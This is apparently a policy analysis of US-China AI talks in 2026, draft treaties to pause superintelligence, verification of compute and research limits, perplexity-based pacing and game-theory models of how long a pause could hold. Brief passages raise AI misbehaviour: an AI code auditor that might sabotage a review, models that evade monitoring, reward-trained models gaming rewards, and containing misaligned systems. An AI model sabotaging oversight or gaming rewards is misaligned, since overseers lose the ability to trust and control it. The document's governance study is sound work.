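Bessent described a more specific result in a CNBC interview the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by SI, and counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in several ways that differ in meaning. In one version, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, while in another, SI must not be autonomous in "major military actions". An automatic gun that shoots down an incoming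 drone would fall under the first version but probably not the second.

What the public knows of this understanding comes from Bessent's account. Neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Without a published text, Congress cannot examine the terms and nobody can hold either president to specific wording. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise had a firmer basis because both governments stated it publicly, though it covered far fewer military decisions than the Shenzhen understanding.

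Compliance would also be hard to verify. An outsider watching a missile launch can't tell whether an officer considered the decision for an hour or approved a computer's recommendation in two seconds. A state that wanted speed could keep a person formally involved and still let the software decide in practice.

The promise was probably easy to make, because commanders have their own reasons to want control of their weapons. Bessent stressed it had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

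### The November session and the Miami summit

The dialogue's next exchange was due in November, but there is no public sign that a separate session took place. A week before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent still described it as upcoming, and on 17 November neither government had announced a date. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month and reported no session. In the article, Gilad Abiri proposed that the talks turn next to what developers must do before they release a system.

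The governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. Or officials may have held talks privately. Either would fit the September texts, which did not promise a communiqué or specify who would attend. But missing the first deadline, or meeting it with no public evidence, is a poor start for a process meant to build confidence.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The announced topic is trade. They still have to agree on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods in each direction and on the future of a tariff truce that expires in January. They could also use the meeting to define an incident or publish the military understanding, but neither government has publicly promised to do either. The United States, which is hosting the summit, has already asked the G20 to stay out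 of governing AI.

### The results on Amodei's ladder

Amodei describes increasingly ambitious agreements, from bans on a few dangerous uses, through testing before release, to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The results of 2026 reach at most the first level.

| Result | Place on the ladder | Limits research? |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Below the lowest rung | No |
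| Incident channel | Below the lowest rung | No |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Lowest rung, if both governments confirm it | No |
| Exchange of testing methods, as Bessent expected | Preparation for the middle rung | No |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Impossible to place without a definition | No known limit |

The military understanding is the closest to an actual restriction because it would rule out a dangerous use of AI, but a laboratory could obey it and still train a far more capable model. An exchange of testing methods could prepare for a shared rule on testing. Until such a rule exists, each company decides what to do with its test results, within its own country's law. Nobody in either government has publicly proposed to the other a limit on training runs or on automated AI research.

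The incident channel could still affect research indirectly. In the race game, a government that learns of serious accidents may raise its estimate of p, and a shared record of accidents could bring the two governments' estimates closer. This depends on honest reporting, which is doubtful when a report would embarrass a leading company or reveal what its newest model can do. A government that hopes to stay ahead also has a reason to play down its own accidents.

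The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both superpowers and probably did more than the 1963 hotline to bring about the treaty banning most nuclear tests. Supporters of small steps can still point out that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty less than two months after the hotline agreement. But the superpowers did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when each could count the other's launchers by satellite.

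## The draft treaty to halt superintelligence and how research limits could be checked

The 2026 talks set no limit on training runs or automated research. The most detailed account of what such limits would involve is an unofficial draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It has fifteen articles in legal language, with reasons for each. Scher, Abecassis and their two colleagues all work at MIRI and want governments to stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which could take decades.

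They thought neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty, and Trump's remarks since then suggest this is still true of the United States. They therefore sketched a path in six stages. The two leaders would start with a joint declaration on responsible AI. Their officials would then open secure channels and notify each other of large training runs before negotiating limits. The incident channel of September 2026 would belong to the second stage.

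### Two countries in charge

Any country could join the treaty, but the United States and China would run it through an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. A technical body under the Council would update the rules, coordinate inspections and collect declarations. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

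Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty therefore needs nearly every country, and it offers them a bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while non-members normally could not buy the chips or the machines that make them. Taiwan, which few governments recognise as a state, could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

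The need for agreement in the Council creates a serious weakness. A member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and if the Council approved, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both sit on the Council, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. Baruch had fought to remove a veto of this kind. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, and each country would still have its own spies. Each would also have inspectors at the other's declared sites, but a cheater would do the forbidden work at an undeclared one.

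### Limits on training

The draft's limits apply to the total number of operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Many existing models exceed the ceiling. DeepSeek used roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3, and by mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. States have previously accepted limits below what they held. A 1922 naval treaty, for example, obliged the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.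 The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

A company that wanted to train a model in the middle range would have to submit all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. They could not take data away, but they would have seen it. This is a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security.

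In return, violations would be easier to recognise. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could test for. It therefore adds that any unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An inspector would only have to count operations, not judge a company's intentions. The American consultants of 1946 also wanted violations to be easy to recognise when they proposed that only an international authority should run uranium plants.

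### Finding the chips

Inspectors must know where the chips are before they can count operations. The draft requires governments to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

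At declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the work to check the operator's description of it. They could also replace the cables between chips with slower ones. With current methods, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run one, so slower cables would prevent training but still allow the chips to run models. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

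The 16-chip threshold makes sense in terms of time. A training run of C operations on n chips takes

time = C / (n × s × u)

where s is the speed of one chip and u is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues put it at two years, because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format that the chip processes twice as fast. Few cheaters would wait even that long for a model that was already behind the frontier when they started.

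Small clusters would be hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily locate a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Their timetable allows two years to register clusters of 16 to 100 chips, although the treaty text gives governments 120 days. Neither country could therefore be sure, for a long time after signing, that the other had declared everything.

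### Outsiders and countries that leave

The treaty would let members act against anyone who tried to build superintelligence, even in a country that had not joined. They would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, a member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacking member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack.

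The draft treaty puts the threat of sabotage into law, with a much clearer red line than the "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks wants to deter. But the promise not to retaliate would bind only members. If a nuclear-armed country such as Russia stayed out, it could treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war. An American president also seems unlikely to accept a Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas, even if a treaty allowed it. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but caution that a precedent shows only that states can take such a step, not that it works.

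A member could leave the treaty on a year's notice. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and it could still face attack afterwards if it resumed the forbidden work. Other countries might impose these terms on a small state. If the United States or China left, only the other would be strong enough to enforce them. Scher and colleagues mention a stricter option, left out of the draft, in which each country could permanently shut down the other's clusters through a built-in switch.

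### Why the treaty also limits research

Chip limits weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would then take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years. The sixteen undeclared chips that would need five years today could then do the work in about three weeks. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

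Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A limit that looked safe could become obsolete with little warning. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that hardly needs specialised chips.

The draft treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways to train a model across many scattered clusters, which would let cheaters pool small hidden sites. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. The treaty's technical body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research, and each member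 would have to punish violators.

The United States did something similar with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen had worked it out. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this rule is compatible with free speech. Nuclear weapons design was also a narrower subject than the training of general-purpose AI and had fewer civilian uses.

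The research ban is less clear than the training limits. An inspector can count the operations used in training, but would have to predict an idea's effects to decide whether it would "significantly" raise capabilities. A method that makes a medical model cheaper to train might do the same for a chatbot. Cheaters could therefore plausibly claim a peaceful purpose, as they can under the treaty on biological weapons.

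### How much computing an experiment needs

A secret research group might need very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports a study by Scher's MIRI colleague Peter Barnett of the methods behind DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total operations.

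Eight H100s at 40 per cent utilisation perform 10^21 FLOP in 3.6 days, so a group could run about a hundred experiments of that size a year. The draft treaty would let anyone own twice as many chips without declaring them, and would require approval only for training runs at least ten times as large. The group would be breaking the research ban but none of the rules on chips or training. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

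There is also evidence that small experiments are not enough. The Google engineers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer have said that many ideas work well in small tests and then disappoint in larger ones. Scher also cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A secret group could produce plenty of ideas on eight chips but would struggle to tell which mattered without a bigger cluster, which others could detect more easily.

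The two findings are compatible, since about half the innovations in Barnett's study needed more computing. But past experiments are an imperfect guide to what a hidden group could do. Researchers at well-equipped companies had little reason to use less computing, and under a ban they would learn to do more with small tests, as DeepSeek learned to work with slower chips. How much a shortage of computing slows frontier research is still disputed.

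A ban would also deter people from frontier research, because most researchers want legal jobs and investors would avoid a field that could send them to prison. Scher informally estimates that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. He calls the estimate speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced.

If progress were proportional to effort, then even at the upper figure, 10 per cent of the former effort, the computing needed for a given capability would take ten years instead of one to fall to a third. But the first researchers on a problem probably contribute more than the last. If progress were proportional to the square root of effort, the same fall would take about three years. The deterrent would also do little against a government programme. The Soviet state, for example, paid and protected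 scientists who broke a treaty it had signed.

### Ways to check a research ban

Scher lists four groups of measures, 28 in total, that could help check compliance. Eight concern secret projects, twelve concern companies and researchers known to have the necessary skills, five concern the use of declared chips, and three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. Educating researchers about the rules, for example, makes violations less likely but does not detect them.

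Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to detect secret projects. Governments could pay people who report violations, as the American securities regulator does. It gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But when a government is the violator, there may be no fine to share, and insiders may come forward late. Vladimir Pasechnik defected seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons, and a delay that long would make the information useless against a secret AI project.

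International inspectors could also search suspected sites under a warrant. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so nobody knows how a government would react. MIRI's draft is weaker on this point because of the Council veto.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would be easier to watch, because inspectors would know where to find them. Full-time auditors could work inside them, as resident inspectors have done at American nuclear power stations since 1978. Anthropic has voluntarily taken a step in this direction by promising outside evaluators access like that of employees, though these evaluators assess safety and do not enforce a ban.

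An AI system could also read all of a company's code and alert inspectors only when it found signs of banned research. This might ease the trade-off between transparency and security, since a rival's inspectors would learn about the violation without seeing everything else. Many companies already use automated tools to find bugs in their code. But the inspectors would have to be sure that the company had submitted all its code, that nobody could trick the system, and that the system itself would not sabotage the review.

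One of the most promising measures relies on the need to test ideas at scale. Suppose a secret group discovers a better training method on a few hidden chips. To benefit fully, it would have to train a large model, and the treaty would place nearly all big clusters under inspection. Inspectors would compare the code for each training run with a list of known methods, and an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. This check would fail only if the group also had a large secret data centre, which satellites and electricity records might reveal.

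Inspectors could also require that declared chips run only approved models. The closest precedent is the software that film and music companies use to prevent copying, and users have often defeated it.

To keep dangerous tools from spreading, governments could stop companies from training models that are good at AI research. Scher suggests, for example, capping code at 5 per cent of the training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But testers can't yet prove that a model lacks an ability, because somebody may later find a way to bring it out. Companies could guard their existing models more closely, but their security would be unlikely to stop a determined state.

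### When AI systems do the research

The draft treaty would have inspectors concentrate on training and let people run old models fairly freely, because in August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable of contributing much to superintelligence. That assumption is weaker now that Anthropic's experiment of April 2026 has shown that AI agents can do research. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one.

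Governments would therefore have to monitor what people ask AI models to do. Many AI companies already scan conversations for forbidden uses such as making biological weapons, and could add AI research to the list. Proving to a foreign inspector that they had scanned every conversation would be much harder. Users could also disguise their requests, possibly with help from a capable model.

Scher thinks automation could make verification easier in one way, because watching AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people. Inspectors could read every instruction given to an AI system doing research and every line of code it wrote. But an AI system is easy to copy and hard to find, especially if it is small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

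The greater danger is a secret data centre. A hidden project now needs chips and skilled people, who may talk, change jobs or defect. If AI systems could do all the work, it would need only the chips and a copy of a capable model. Only a few technicians and officials could then become whistleblowers, just when intelligence agencies most needed them. The delay since the draft appeared has therefore made its research ban harder to check, and further delay would make it harder still.

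### A cap on computing alone

Some campaigners want to limit computing without banning research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". Governments would register chips, limit how many factories make and check who buys them. The chips could shut down automatically if a cluster exceeded its limit. Inspectors would not need to interview researchers or read their code, which would avoid many of the objections to MIRI's draft.

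Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better methods would soon make any fixed limit obsolete. They want an expert panel to lower the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing. If the necessary computing fell to a third each year, a limit that started at 10^25 FLOP would have to drop to 10^22 in a little over six years. The panel would then be restricting training runs that sixteen chips can finish in days or weeks. A limit without a research ban could delay superintelligence by several years, but only if governments kept tightening it. The automatic shutdown is not ready yet, and Scher and colleagues cite one estimate that secure controls of this kind are two to five years away.

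Another option is to limit the share of its computing that a company uses to make its models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that devotes 64 per cent of its computing to such research. The company would shift most of that share to serving customers and safety work, and auditors would verify the split. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. That is at the lower end of the delay Amodei thought useful, but they expect it to be too short to prevent a disaster unless governments used the time to prepare something more durable.

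This proposal has an advantage over limits on single training runs, because a thousand small experiments would count towards the total. It would still do nothing about hidden clusters, and the auditors would have to separate research on capabilities from research on safety. Companies would have a strong reason to classify doubtful cases as safety research.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

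In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring the model itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the main stage in which it learns from huge amounts of data. For each piece of text, roughly a word or part of one, the model gives a probability to what comes next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually appeared, then over N pieces

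loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

Developers would commit not to go below an agreed level until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then move to the next level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for laboratories to agree on such limits, with safeguards before each step.

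Unlike a cap on FLOP, a perplexity limit would not need tightening each time pretraining became more efficient, because a company that found a better method would reach the same limit with less compute. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentator known as Tenobrus calls perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

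The loss figures OpenAI published are consistent with Tenobrus's explanation. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, see a remarkable acceleration in them over the past year or so. But the figures come from one company and do not separate better methods from larger training runs, so they do not prove the explanation.

If better methods do explain much of the acceleration, the compute needed to reach a given capability may be falling faster than Scher and colleagues assumed. They assumed it falls to a third each year. If it fell to a tenth each year, for illustration, their chip and training limits would weaken slightly more in two years than in four at the assumed rate.

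### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these figures for OpenAI models:

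| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

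Kaplan also objected that a company could manipulate its perplexity figure by changing how it trained the model or how the test was formatted. Larsen and colleagues suggest that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. A model that learns from rewards may find ways to earn them that its developers did not intend. According to Lorica, Anthropic also pointed out that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models.

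Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about 52 per cent as fast as they did at the frontier of such models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether leading companies follow the same pattern, but if they do, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies would move money and researchers to whatever the limit left free. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good but worse than other ways to pace AI, and would work best alongside them.

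Kaplan prefers to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent, but rival states would find them hard to check. To verify even a perplexity limit, inspectors would have to test an unreleased model on text it had never seen, and the company could hide a better model elsewhere. The figures published so far can't be compared directly, because each company measured loss on its own private code. OpenAI and Anthropic could solve that by agreeing on a common test, but the American and Chinese governments would also have to let each other's inspectors run it.

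## How long a verified pause could last and how it would end

Even a pause that inspectors can verify will end, either because it has achieved its purpose or because a country leaves. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) propose Plan A, a pause with a planned ending. They work at the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They present the plan as a year-by-year story but mean it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

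### Plan A

In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Both declare their chips and put them in data centres that the other side can audit. Companies publish all their AI research, which the AI Futures Project says lets dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. Capabilities keep rising for several years under a ceiling that the two governments raise together. Development pauses in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and restarts in 2040.

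In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains why the pause comes at that level. AI systems as good as top human experts could do most of the research on alignment. Guards could probably keep them inside secure data centres even if they were misaligned, but nobody could count on containing a superintelligence that way.

Alexander also gives reasons to end a pause within a decade or two. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in 2026. The team expects inspectors to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips and thinks a government that hid the rest could reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade. Limits on chips weaken as chips and algorithms improve. Meanwhile the world would still risk nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other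 disasters that advanced AI might help to prevent.

These are good reasons to hurry, but alignment research may still not finish on time. If it doesn't, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely, while the pressures Alexander describes grow. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said he wasn't sure that even a decade would be enough. His team gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. He thought that even under such a plan the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent, but that every alternative was worse.

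Plan A assumes that China will sign because it is losing the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July 2026, questions this because China leads in batteries, robots and electricity generation, and may not believe that being eight months behind in AI will ruin it. The reply from Plan A was that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is probably true, but the country in the lead also has to sign, and American officials have shown little interest while they think they are ahead.

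The critique also warns that the monitoring would let governments read most of what people ask AI systems, in an economy that runs on AI. The authors answered that their plan would still work if much more AI use stayed private.

### Why a paused leader stays ahead

Gan borrows several of the AI Futures Project's numbers to ask how long two rivals would keep to a pause voluntarily. He measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering work of building AI, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A follower, such as China, advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from or copying what the leader has already done:

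dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × r(F_B) + δ × (F − F_B)

The left side is the follower's progress per month. F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The follower's own research starts at speed a and accelerates at rate γ as it gets more chips, while r rises as better models speed up the work. Diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month. Gan sets δ at 10.6 per cent, so diffusion initially supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

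Diffusion fades as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. Suppose a follower is six months behind and moving at a speed of 5, with 4 coming from diffusion and 1 from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower's speed falls to 3 once it has closed half the gap, and to 1 just before it draws level. Gan shows that if the speed of its own research stays constant,

catch-up time ÷ raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

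where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. With u = 4 the result is about 2, so a six-month lead lasts about twelve months.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had already estimated that the American lead was four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan chose his inputs to reproduce the one-year estimate, so his model explains that estimate but doesn't confirm it.

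### Why the response window shrinks

During a pause, the visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity, because of diminishing returns, doubles every twelve. A follower that started cheating after two years would therefore begin research four times as fast as one that cheated on the first day. A follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. The leader has to detect the cheating and restart its own research within that time.

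A shorter window requires more monitoring, and Gan calculates when the cost becomes too high. In his example each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out successfully and 1 if both race. A breakout that inspectors discover in time turns into a race. Cheating is therefore a gamble between 3.2 and 1, and a 32 per cent chance of discovery makes it no better than complying. If m is the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a breakout and w is the window in months, deterrence requires

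m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

Monitoring costs each country 27m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so m can't exceed 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. After month 18.9, the follower's catch-up time is shorter than that, so the two countries would no longer choose to pay for enough monitoring.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
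|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries. This makes them less tempted to cheat and more willing to pay for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

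Deterrence in this model is weak, however. At the minimum level of monitoring, 68 per cent of any attempted breakouts would succeed. Limiting that to 10 per cent would require six times as much monitoring. Even at the start of the pause, that would cost more than three times what either country gains by cooperating.

### Comparison with Plan A's five years

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. In Gan's main example, cooperation lasts less than a third of that, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, just over half. That figure partly reflects the three-year pause that Gan modelled, because after month 31.8 the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up. A five-year pause would not offer that protection until much later, and by the end of its fourth year a cheater could catch up in only about two months, according to Gan's equation.

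The six-month gap also fits Plan A badly, because Chinese and American companies would be roughly level by 2035, after six years of open research. Any secret advance would then put the cheater ahead at once, so the outcome depends on how large a lead is decisive. If a decisive lead takes twelve months of full-speed progress, cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If six months is enough, the two countries can't sustain cooperation at all at Gan's baseline monitoring cost.

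### How far the assumptions hold

Gan's figure for compute growth is plausible but uncertain. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled every nine months since 2024 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If the installed total grew at the same pace, cooperation in Gan's example would last roughly 26 months instead of 18.9. But in November Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, or doubled about every five and a half months. That measure may matter more once agents do most of the research, though Epoch AI expects this growth to slow.

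A gap of about six months agrees with Epoch AI's average of seven months between American and Chinese models. How the follower keeps up matters more than the size of the gap. If diffusion from the leader supplied 41 per cent of the follower's progress instead of 81 per cent, the follower's own research would have to be much stronger. It would then catch a paused leader in 7.6 months, and cooperation would last only 2.5 months. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on American work.

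The national payoffs have even less support. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to control of AI. His main example assumes that each country would have half the control after an open race. If the leader instead expected 55 per cent, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the last supportable date would fall to month 10.8.

Gan also assumes that a country loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In his own simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause would pass the frozen leader, but the leader would still reach top-expert AI first after restarting. If reaching that level first is what matters, the cheating would fail, and the agreement would be safer than his dates suggest.

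The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which chose the numbers for illustration. Gan's game uses lower figures to represent the danger as governments see it. With the simulation's own risks, an immediate race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not credible. Cooperation can then be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, avoiding a race is worth less, and cooperation fails almost immediately at the baseline cost.

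Negotiators therefore can't use Gan's dates to predict how long a real treaty would last. His argument that growing compute gives cheaters an advantage is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the payoffs, though it does assume that cheaters can use the new chips.

### If chip growth is capped too

If the follower's research capacity stopped growing, the catch-up time in Gan's equation would stay constant during the pause. A cap on world chip production could stop that growth, and so could audits that kept every new chip away from secret projects.

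In Gan's model, the follower's own research matches what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute could do. Under his assumptions, a secret project of that size, working alone, would need almost four years to go from automated engineering to top-expert AI if its chips multiplied as fast as the leader's, and about twenty years if its stock of chips stayed fixed. The twenty-year figure is consistent with the AI Futures Project's estimate that a government hiding 1.5 per cent of its chips would need more than a decade. Plan A could therefore let total compute grow, as long as the audits worked.

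Better algorithms would still help a cheater. MIRI's draft treaty assumes algorithmic progress equivalent to compute doubling about every seven and a half months. If a secret project could use all of that progress, then even with no new chips its research would accelerate almost as fast as in Gan's example.

Critics discussing the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that open research would make this problem worse, because published ideas reach everyone. Plan A's defenders replied that the plan tries to slow algorithmic progress and get most improvement from larger training runs. Companies also have less reason to look for methods they must immediately share with competitors. But that weaker incentive may not stop researchers from sharing good ideas. Google, for example, published the transformer, and its competitors built their businesses on it.

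One participant preferred to restrict the chip supply heavily and accept that algorithms would improve slowly, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Plan A already has a looser limit, under which countries would trade compute permits to keep their economies from more than doubling each year. A strict cap would sacrifice much of that growth. It would also make a hidden cluster more valuable, because everyone else would have fewer chips.

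### Conditions for ending an agreement

Governments also need to decide when it is safe to end a pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap on training compute agreed by China and NATO members. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveys defines when its work would be finished. Most of their exit clauses deal with a member that wants to leave early.

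How a pause should end depends on what the agreement is for. Governments might want to prevent AI from escaping human control, keep military deterrence stable, stop terrorists from misusing AI or avoid mass unemployment. Two governments could accept the same limit for different reasons and later disagree about whether it had served its purpose.

Finke wants a condition for raising or removing the cap to track the real danger, even when companies try to manipulate it. It should also be easy to verify, preserve national sovereignty and have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. A fixed date, for example, is easy to verify but doesn't track the danger. Finke considers progress in safety research and in society's preparations the most accurate test, but governments could argue for years about whether that progress was sufficient.

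Most conditions also give somebody a way to block or manipulate the ending:

| Condition for easing or ending the limit | Who could interfere |
|---|---|
| A fixed date | Companies could prepare to race as soon as the limit expires |
| No serious AI incidents | Anyone who wants to keep the limit could cause one |
| Approval by an expert council | Experts could overrule governments that weigh the risks differently |
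| A joint global AI project | A state whose participation is required could refuse to join |
| Consent of every member | Any member could refuse |

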